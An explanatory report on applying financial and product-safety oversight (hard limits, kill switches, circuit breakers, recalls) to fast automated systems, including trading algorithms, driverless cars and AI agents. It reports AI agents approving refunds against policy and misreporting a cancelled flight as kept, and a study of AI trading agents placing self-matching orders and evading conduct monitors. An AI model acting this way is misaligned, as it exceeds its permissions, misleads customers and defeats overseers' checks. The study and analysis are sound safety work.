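# Applying oversight practices from finance and product safety to fast automated decision systems

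## What is a fast automated decision system, and why can people not check every decision?

A fast automated decision system makes and carries out decisions faster than a person could review each one. Examples include trading algorithms, driverless cars, weapons that engage targets on their own, and AI agents (software built on an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions, such as purchases or trades, with little human input). Whether a system counts as fast depends on how quickly the people in charge can review its decisions. A company's refund agent works far more slowly than a trading algorithm, but if it issues 200 refunds a minute, staff cannot review them all before the money goes out.

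Organisations have long guarded against bad decisions by having a second person check them first. Fast automated systems make most of their decisions too quickly for this. Financial and product-safety regulators have decades of practice with possible substitutes: limits on what a firm's software may do, trading halts, approval before sale, recalls, and rules that make companies pay for the harm they cause.

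### Three examples

High-frequency trading firms use algorithms that buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied the races that occur when several firms try to exploit the same brief price difference. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and there was about one race a minute in each of the largest London shares. According to NBER's summary of the study, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data covered 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015 and included 2.2 billion messages between firms and the London Stock Exchange, or about 51 million a day. A reviewer who spent one second on each message would get through 28,800 in an eight-hour shift, so checking a day's messages would have taken nearly 1,800 reviewers, and the orders they checked would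 already have succeeded or failed.

A driverless car has fewer decisions to make, but it cannot wait for help with most of them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide, or one person for every 43 cars. These staff do not watch the cars continuously. They answer questions the cars send, and the driving software can use or reject their advice. The signal typically takes 150 milliseconds each way for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers nearly seven metres during the round trip to an overseas centre, not counting the time the person needs to think. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven driverless-car companies, found average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least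 300 milliseconds. None of the seven would disclose how often its remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on them.

Refunds are a common early job for AI agents. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it involves exceptions and judgement that fixed rules handle badly. The guide also recommends human oversight of large refunds, cancelled orders and payments until the company has reason to trust the agent. Digital Today quoted Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president, describing a customer-service agent that approved refunds that broke company policy.

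### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can intervene, but actions go ahead without approval. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines the second arrangement causally, as one in which the process produces a decision by default and the person has some way to prevent, change or override it. On that definition, someone who watches all day and never steps in still has a role, because they would have objected to a bad output. This holds only if they would have noticed the bad output in time. Waymo's remote staff fit neither description well, because they approve only what the car refers to them and may never see a mistake that the software makes with confidence.

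People struggle to approve every decision because there are so many, and repeated approval also makes their review worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on automation research to describe several ways this happens. Users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. An agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and they lose the skills needed to spot the error as the system takes over the work. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, but the problems it describes can occur even when an agent performs well, and a reliable agent may make them worse because its overseer gets less practice.

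Checking decisions can also take too much work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that for many analytical tasks a proper check means repeating the work that the system was supposed to save. This argument is strong when a system assesses a large body of evidence. It is weaker for a refund, where a clerk can compare a claim with a receipt in less time than it takes to deal with the customer.

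The person checking a decision can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and asked remote assistance whether the bus's signals were active. A remote worker in Michigan replied "No", according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car then illegally drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

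Financial authorities have begun to accept that human approval of every action will not last. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England on 30 June 2026, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", and that existing frameworks were not designed with autonomous agents in mind. She was looking ahead, and noted that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, while shopping agents mostly made recommendations and left the customer to pay.

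Her use of "all" leaves room for people to approve some actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a person in the loop for actions above a certain value or involving vulnerable people, a person on the loop for routine monitoring, and periodic review of overall results. It also calls approval of every action by a long-running agent "impossible by construction". This is an overstatement, because a company can make its agent wait for approval at each step, although the agent would then be slow and the company would in most cases have little reason to use it.

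### Before, during and after the decision

Oversight can act before, during or after a decision. Before the system runs, people can test it, approve it, or set a hard limit, which automatically blocks any action that would exceed a preset bound. While it runs, they can watch for alerts, which warn people but do not block anything by themselves. They can also use a kill switch, which stops one firm's system and cancels its pending actions, or a circuit breaker, which pauses or slows activity for everyone in a market or network that crosses a threshold. After a decision, oversight can include audits, compensation and recalls. In a recall, a maker declares a safety defect and must fix, replace or withdraw the affected products.

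*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction, with the labels anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous. In the study, tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers later. This let them read at their own pace, but by then the students had already received any bad answers. The paper predicts that this kind of after-the-fact review will become more common as systems act more on their own.

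A hard limit belongs with the measures taken beforehand, because that is when a person exercises judgement. It does not fit this scheme perfectly, since the software checks the limit at the moment of action. Someone may spend a week choosing a limit that the software then applies in a fraction of a second.

### How much harm happens before a stop

The exposure before stop is the harm done between the first wrong action and the moment the system is stopped. If harm builds up at a steady rate, it follows from a simple product:

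exposure before stop = harm per minute × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

A hypothetical company uses an agent that pays 200 refunds a minute, each worth $50. A fault makes 2% of the refunds wrong, so the company loses $200 a minute on four wrong refunds. If staff need 30 minutes to notice the fault, 10 to agree that the agent should stop, and 5 to find the right person and switch it off, the company loses $9,000 over those 45 minutes.

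If the company had set a hard limit of $50,000 on total payouts, the agent would have reached it in five minutes, because it pays out $10,000 a minute in valid and wrong refunds combined. The loss would have been $1,000. The limit would then block valid refunds too. The table shows both arrangements up to the 45th minute, along with a worse fault in which every refund is wrong.

| Share of refunds that are wrong | What stops the agent | Running time | Loss | Valid refunds blocked by minute 45 |
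|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Staff | 45 minutes | $9,000 | 0 |
| 2% | Hard limit | 5 minutes | $1,000 | 7,840 |
| 100% | Staff | 45 minutes | $450,000 | 0 |
| 100% | Hard limit | 5 minutes | $50,000 | 0 |

With the small fault, the limit saves $8,000 and delays 7,840 valid refunds, so it pays for itself if each delay costs the company less than about a dollar. With the large fault, the limit is clearly worth having, because it caps the loss at $50,000 whatever has gone wrong and however long the staff take. But the volume of payouts triggers the limit whether or not there is a fault, so an agent working perfectly would also reach it after five minutes. Evidence on trading limits can show how firms choose such limits in practice and how well they have held.

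Any term in the brackets can be the largest. Detection is slow when most of the output looks normal. Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft told Digital Today that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale. The same article describes a beverage maker whose AI system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering production until there were hundreds of thousands of surplus units.

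Deciding to intervene can be the slowest step, even when the danger is in plain view. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and became trapped in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The button worked, and anyone present had the authority to use it.

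Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, which two language models had coded independently, and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the cause for informational and economic harms was mostly a lack of legal authority to intervene, which lengthens the time to decide. For physical harms and harms involving AI agents, it was mostly a lack of technical means, which lengthens the time to act. The 80% figure probably overstates how rarely stops work, since a fault halted early may cause no harm and never enter an incident database.

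The formula is least useful when harm does not occur at a steady rate. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a failure can spread through linked agents faster than a person can intervene, so the harm per minute may rise while staff deliberate. A car can also do all its damage in one second. Stopping it faster then protects only the next person, and protecting the first depends on measures in place before the car set off.

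### Financial regulation and product-safety regulation

Financial regulators oversee banks, brokers, exchanges and payment firms to protect customers and keep markets orderly. Much of their experience with fast software goes back to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Chesterman (2020), in *Move Fast and Break Things*, describes how the Dow Jones index of US shares lost nearly 1,000 points within fifteen minutes, and how most prices had recovered by three o'clock. At one point, trading programs passed the same contracts back and forth more than 27,000 times in fourteen seconds. Investigators needed five months to explain the crash. Regulators can use trading limits and market halts, known as circuit breakers, partly because shares trade through a common venue. This is a place, such as an exchange, that every action must pass through and whose operator can block or pause it. Chesterman doubts that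 circuit breakers will solve all the problems that speed creates.

Product-safety regulation covers goods such as cars, medical devices and household appliances, and aims mainly to prevent injury. Thousands of units share one design, so it focuses on the maker, through testing or approval before sale and through recalls and liability afterward. Driverless cars bring fast decisions into this older system. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 times that school year that its cars had illegally passed school buses. The Austin incident with the remote worker happened the following month.

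### Four points of comparison

Whether a practice from finance or product safety suits another kind of system depends first on the objective, which is what the oversight is there to protect. The objective determines what counts as harm in the exposure formula, whether lost money, disorderly prices, injuries or deaths. The second factor is the time horizon, which is how quickly oversight must act to prevent most of the harm. That was minutes in the Flash Crash and may be months for a defect that shows up only after many miles of driving.

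Accountability concerns who must explain a decision and who must pay for any harm it causes. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal disagreed in February 2024 and, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. That chatbot only gave out information, whereas an agent that spends money may involve a model developer, a software supplier and a payment firm as well as the company that uses it.

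The last point is tolerance for recoverable errors, which are wrong decisions whose effects someone can reverse, or fully make good with money, at acceptable cost. When most errors are recoverable, a regulator can let a system run and correct it afterwards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that undoing an agent's actions requires a clearly defined safe state to go back to, and that some actions leave none. Even a refund may not fully make up for an error. *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*, a report on the travel blog View from the Wing of one passenger's complaint in August 2026, describes an airline assistant that cancelled both halves of a return trip after confirming that it had kept the flight home. Delta refunded all her miles and taxes but reportedly could not restore the flight, and a new one-way ticket would have cost her nearly twice as much.

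## Can limits set in advance contain a faulty system?

A hard limit can contain a faulty system if it caps the right quantity and applies at a point that every action must pass through. Share trading offers detailed evidence because US and EU rules require trading firms to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Most of the public evidence concerns failures, since an order that a limit rejects harms nobody and seldom leads to an investigation. In 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and no working limit stopped its orders. In 2022, limits at Citigroup blocked over half of a mistaken $444 billion sell order but let the rest through.

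### The US Market Access Rule

An investor who is not a member of an exchange trades through a broker, which sends the order under its own identifier. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, adopted Rule 15c3-5 to make brokers control the risks of everything they send. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject an order in any of these cases:

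- The order would take the customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold.
- Its price or size falls outside set bounds, either on its own or together with other orders over a short period.
- It appears to duplicate an earlier order.
- The customer may not trade that security, or the order does not yet meet some other legal condition.

Suppose a customer has used $9.5 million of a $10 million threshold. An order for $400,000 passes, but the software rejects the next one, for $200,000, even if the trade is sensible. The check works the same way whether a person, an algorithm or a software fault produced the order.

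The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". This matters because a customer who wants to trade quickly has a reason to loosen a check that gets in the way. A customer that is a registered broker may take over some of the legal checks by written contract if it knows the final customer better, but the broker that sends the order keeps the financial limits and the overall responsibility.

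The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds but gives no figures. Each broker chooses its own, so a limit can be too high to catch much. The rule also does not mention a kill switch. It does require brokers to give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades and to review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify those controls.

### What the EU rules add

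The EU's counterpart is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and it also covers testing, monitoring and shutdown. Before using a new or substantially changed algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live trading system and check that it works properly with the exchange's software. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise its use. The firm also sets limits for the launch, including how many different securities the algorithm may trade and on how many exchanges.

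Once a year the firm must run its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. It must also record every material change to its trading software, including who made the change and who approved it.

RTS 6 requires a firm's software to check each order's price, value and number of shares before sending it, and to cap the number of messages the firm sends. It also requires a throttle that counts how many times a strategy has run and, after a set number of repetitions, disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The throttle helps with unfamiliar faults because it can stop the system before anyone recognises what has gone wrong.

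Staff can send an order that the checks have blocked, but only as a temporary exception for a specific trade. The risk department must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. Orders from clients who trade through the firm's connection must always pass through the firm's controls. Only the firm may change the limits, even if another company supplies the software.

Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor the algorithm in real time. The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. The regulation requires people to act "as soon as possible" but sets no specific time limit for their response.

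The kill switch must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all exchanges. To cancel only the faulty ones, the firm needs to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, which RTS 6 also requires. According to ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, a single decision by the firm should be enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

Cancelling pending orders does not prevent a faulty program from sending new ones, so RTS 6 separately requires arrangements for shutting the program down without disrupting the market. Neither step reverses a completed trade, so a firm that has bought a billion dollars' worth of shares by mistake still owns them unless the exchange agrees to cancel the trades.

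### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, and the Market Access Rule had applied to it for more than a year. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order, traces the fault to 2003. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code in the order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Power Peg had used a running count of shares traded to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the count to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if someone activated Power Peg, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

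In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. Knight's staff installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and Knight had no procedure requiring a colleague to check the work. As a result, the setting started the new code on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth.

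The first signs were emails that an internal system began sending at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. They named the router and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them to a group of staff before trading opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders. For these, the router sent millions of orders, which produced over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. About 45 minutes later, Knight had bought roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It eventually lost more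 than $460 million on these positions.

Other investors felt the effects too. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some people who traded those shares that morning paid too much or received too little, and others gained.

Knight did have limits. One capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Another set a $2 million ceiling on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The tool that staff used to watch positions produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so they had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

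The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, an average of about $148 million a minute. At that rate, a $2 million limit with the power to block orders would have stopped the router in about one second. A limit that low might also have interrupted legitimate trading, because the account held positions from several sources. The SEC pointed to comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it as another possible control. That check would not have needed a precise threshold, because the router sent out thousands of orders for each one that came in.

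### What an earlier stop would have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, the exposure formula gives these results:

| Time until the router stops | Loss | Saving compared with 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |
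| 30 minutes | $307 million | $153 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $0 |

Knight probably did not lose money at a steady rate. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and customer orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. If this increased the losses in later minutes, an early stop would have saved more than the table's estimate. The final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could unload the shares, so no minute-by-minute figure can be exact.

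Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, so Knight spent most of the 45 minutes finding the cause and deciding what to do, while the router remained connected. Knight had no written procedure for such incidents, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have helped even if nobody understood the fault. Acting on the early emails could have prevented the loss altogether.

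Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Its compliance review had a similar gap. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

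The settlement was the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the error had already cost it. The case provides strong evidence of what can happen without a working hard limit, but little evidence of how well such a limit works when a system malfunctions.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading company did have working hard limits when a trader made a typing error ten years later. The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so this created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. Because a data feed was unavailable, the one field the trader checked showed minus 58 million, which looked right. Other fields showed the true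 total.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, follows the basket through Citigroup's systems:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits cancel the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Remaining orders reach the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
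| Automatic controls suspend orders that have begun to sell | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stay active until the trader cancels them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

In its public summary, the FCA credits Citigroup's controls with blocking $255 billion of orders. Of that, $7 billion failed because of missing data and closed markets, so the limits on order size blocked $248 billion. These limits cancelled any order for a single stock that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The other 291 orders, worth $196 billion in total, were each small enough to pass.

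Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the value of the whole basket. Its equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled every order before any shares were sold. London also had a hard limit that compared an order with a stock's normal daily trading volume, but it applied only to orders that went straight to an exchange. If it had also covered orders that went through the algorithm, it too would have cancelled the whole basket.

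Even the New York limit would catch only very large mistakes. At $4 billion, it was 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would have allowed a $580 million basket created by typing one extra zero. A desk that sometimes makes very large trades on purpose cannot set the limit much lower without blocking those trades.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, less than 1% of what had reached the algorithm. The amount was this small partly because the algorithm divided the orders into pieces to sell over the rest of the day, which gave the automatic suspensions and the trader time to act. Limiting how fast a system can act reduces the harm per minute, so it helps even when people are slow to notice a fault.

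Citigroup lost $48 million in about 14 minutes, or roughly $3.5 million a minute, a third of Knight's rate. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

### Why the alerts failed

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator that oversees the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms, distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A trader cannot override a hard block. A soft block is closer to an alert, because the order goes ahead once the trader clicks to dismiss it.

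The mistaken basket produced 711 warnings in a single window, 65 of them for hard blocks. The window displayed only 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss all the soft blocks without scrolling down. The most useful warning, for baskets worth more than $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. It did not give the basket's value because the system lacked the market data to calculate it. Missing data had also weakened the trader's own check. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final window that gave the remaining total of about $196 billion.

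Citigroup's monitoring teams did no better. Within six seconds, the trading system produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it usually monitored clients' orders. Its staff saw the market fall and called other desks to find out why, but did not connect the fall with the alerts on their own system. A separate team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

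The trader discovered the error at 9:07, about ten minutes after the sales began, while looking at a different screen. Cancelling the basket then took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. Under ESMA's standard for kill switches, one decision should be enough to cancel it.

Hard limits can also become outdated. One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and had not reviewed it since. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. Within two weeks, Citigroup returned the threshold to 5%, cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, and gave London a $4 billion limit on baskets.

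The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised these weaknesses in Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. It also found that the firm had tested its systems one at a time but not how an order moved from one to the next. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

One incident cannot establish how reliable hard limits are in general. But Citigroup's hard limits and alerts both applied to the same mistaken basket within the same few minutes, so comparing them is fairer than comparing controls at two different firms. The hard limits blocked every order that exceeded them, but their coverage was incomplete. The alerts covered almost everything, but they didn't stop any orders because the people who received them dismissed them, missed them or did not understand them.

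### Limits on AI trading agents

Some brokers now let AI agents place and cancel orders for customers. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested hard limits on such agents in a simulated exchange. The researchers ran 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, both models from the AI company Anthropic. In each 12-minute session, the model made a decision every minute.

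In some sessions the model had to buy a set quantity cheaply. In others it acted as a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at the same time and tries to profit from the difference between the two prices. The researchers varied whether hard limits applied and whether the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Detection software then looked for several suspicious patterns, including large orders that a trader places and then cancels to move the price.

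All the conduct alerts were self-matches, in which a trader's buy order meets its own sell order. Such trades can make a market look busier than it is. Neither model caused an alert on the buying task. As a market maker without hard limits, Sonnet matched its own orders in 10 of 30 sessions without the reminder and 2 of 30 with it. Haiku did so in 3 of 240. The hard limits prevented all of these alerts by rejecting any order that would trade against the agent's own.

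The limits also reduced the number of units that Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%. Of the 89 orders that the limits rejected, only 16 would have been self-matches. Another 63 broke a rule against placing orders at too many different prices, although none of the alerts in the sessions without limits had concerned that behaviour. A firm could probably keep most of the protection with less lost trading by using the self-match check alone, at least for these two models and tasks.

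The reminder was a less dependable control. It reduced Sonnet's alerts with no detectable drop in trading. Haiku rarely matched its own orders even without the reminder, and adding it made Haiku trade less with no detectable drop in alerts.

### Why zero alerts do not prove good conduct

Once the limits were in place, the detector could not have found a self-match however badly the agent behaved. Sonnet still tried to place 16 self-matching orders. A manager who checked only the alerts would see a perfect score and miss the rejected orders, which show that the agent had not learned to avoid the mistake.

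Nandi and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with limits on size. Let *d* be the normal quantity on offer at the best prices. One hard limit rejects any order that would take the agent's waiting orders on one side of the market above 2*d*. One of the detector's rules raises an alert only if a group of such orders still totals at least 3*d* when the agent trades on the other side. The group totals at most 2*d* when its last order enters. After that, the total can only fall, as other traders fill the orders or the agent cancels them, so it never reaches 3*d*. If *d* changes between orders, the argument still holds with the largest value of *d* in the group. Whenever the limit is stricter than the rule, the rule will raise no alerts, whatever the agent was trying to do.

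A detector can also miss bad conduct that the limits allow. In separate adversarial tests, the researchers found trading patterns that benefited from moving the simulated price without triggering any of the conduct rules. A monitoring tool may also have no alerts at all, as was the case with the one Knight's staff used to watch positions.

The study covers two models from one company, with a single trading account in a simulated market, so its percentages may not apply to real exchanges. The proof about limits and detectors does not depend on the model. It would hold for any system in which a firm sets a lower threshold for blocking an action than for raising an alert.

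### Limits that work without the model

Many published designs for AI trading agents lack hard limits of their own. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, reviewed 15 academic designs and found that none of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven of the designs had released code, and none of that code enforced a position limit or an automatic cap on losses outside the model. Agents built from these designs may still trade with limits, because the released code could not send orders to a broker. Anyone using it for real trading would have to add that part and could add limits at the same time.

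Outside limits are more important when an agent is slow to decide. Wang and Saxena timed one widely used design, TradingAgents, and found that even its fastest configuration typically took more than 240 seconds per decision. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm that waited four minutes for the agent to decide whether to stop would lose about $41 million. A hard limit can reject the next order without waiting for the model.

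An agent that trades through a US broker also has to pass the broker's checks under the Market Access Rule, even if its designers left out similar checks. The broker's checks mainly protect the broker and the market. A customer's threshold could be as high as the value of the whole account, so a faulty agent could lose all of the customer's money without reaching the threshold.

### What a limit needs

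To set a hard limit, a firm needs a quantity it can measure before the system acts and that rises with the possible harm. The value of an order and the amount a refund agent pays out both meet these conditions. A driverless car's speed is also easy to measure, and capping it makes crashes less severe, but a car below the cap can still hit someone.

The firm must also apply the limit at the right level. Citigroup measured each stock order, but the danger lay in the basket as a whole. Similarly, an AI agent that splits one large purchase into fifty small ones would get past a limit on single payments, so the firm would also need to limit the running total.

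A limit can contain a faulty system only if every action passes through the point where the software applies the limit. Brokers can ensure this because their orders leave through systems they control. A company that caps its agent's card payments has not capped the agent's total spending if the agent can also pay by bank transfer. Knight had chosen a suitable quantity to limit and set a figure for it, but had not connected the limit to the router.

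Someone other than the system's user should control the limit, as both the US and EU rules require when customers trade through a broker, and should review it when conditions change. Each firm's limit covers only that firm's orders, so many firms can stay within their limits while their combined selling drives the whole market down.

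## Does halting a whole market or network help?

A short halt can help when trading itself breaks down and buyers briefly disappear, as they did in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. There is less evidence that halts help when prices fall because of bad news, and a badly chosen threshold can make a fall worse. China suspended its new circuit breaker in January 2016, on its fourth day of use.

Unlike a firm's own limits, a circuit breaker responds to everyone's combined trading, so it also stops traders who have done nothing wrong.

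### The Flash Crash

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already falling over the European debt crisis, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against further losses.

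The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, it had combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts, but they rarely hold more than a few thousand, so they soon began selling too. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all trading, while reducing their holdings by only about 2,000. The higher volume made the fund's algorithm sell faster. If volume rises from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, a 9% target rises from 4,500 to 9,000, even if the extra volume comes from firms trading the same contracts back and forth.

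The price fell about 3% in those four minutes. By 2:45 the value of waiting buy orders was down to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, said the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, usually a quarter of a point, had briefly widened to 6.5 points. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place, according to IFM (2011), a financial education body. The pause was meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level.

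When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold roughly 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold about 40,000 more while prices were recovering. The large sale therefore cannot explain the collapse by itself. Buyers were also scarce, and the pause gave them time to return. The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, although the price might have turned around then anyway.

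Individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically after large price moves so that staff could check for bad data and excessive risk. This made sense for each firm, but so many withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholder quotes that market makers had never expected to fill. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. Kill switches can add to the same problem if many firms use them at once.

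The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, explains that a halt required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell only about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold applied only until 2:30 p.m.

### How US halts work now

US exchanges now use price bands for individual shares and a circuit breaker for the whole market. A price band is a range around a stock's recent price, and exchanges cannot carry out trades outside it. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, from a US exchange operator, gives the standard widths:

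| Previous closing price | Large companies and heavily traded funds | Other stocks and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

For a large company's share with a reference price of $25, the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If the cheapest offer to sell drops to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if buyers take those offers or the sellers cancel them in time. Otherwise, trading in that share pauses for five minutes, according to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the committee that runs the bands. The exchange that lists the share can extend the pause by another five minutes, and trading restarts with an auction.

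The bands replaced a simpler rule from June 2010, which paused trading in a share for five minutes after its price had moved 10% in five minutes. Under that rule, extreme trades could happen before the pause began. A band blocks those trades, as a hard limit blocks a firm's oversized order, and many brief disturbances end without a pause.

The market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500 with its previous closing value. The last column shows the index level for each threshold if the previous close were 6,000.

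| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect | Index value |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. | 5,580 |
| 13% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. | 5,220 |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | 4,800 |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. A halt covers more than 9,000 stocks and funds on every US exchange, and the options exchanges also stop trading.

### When many pauses happen at once

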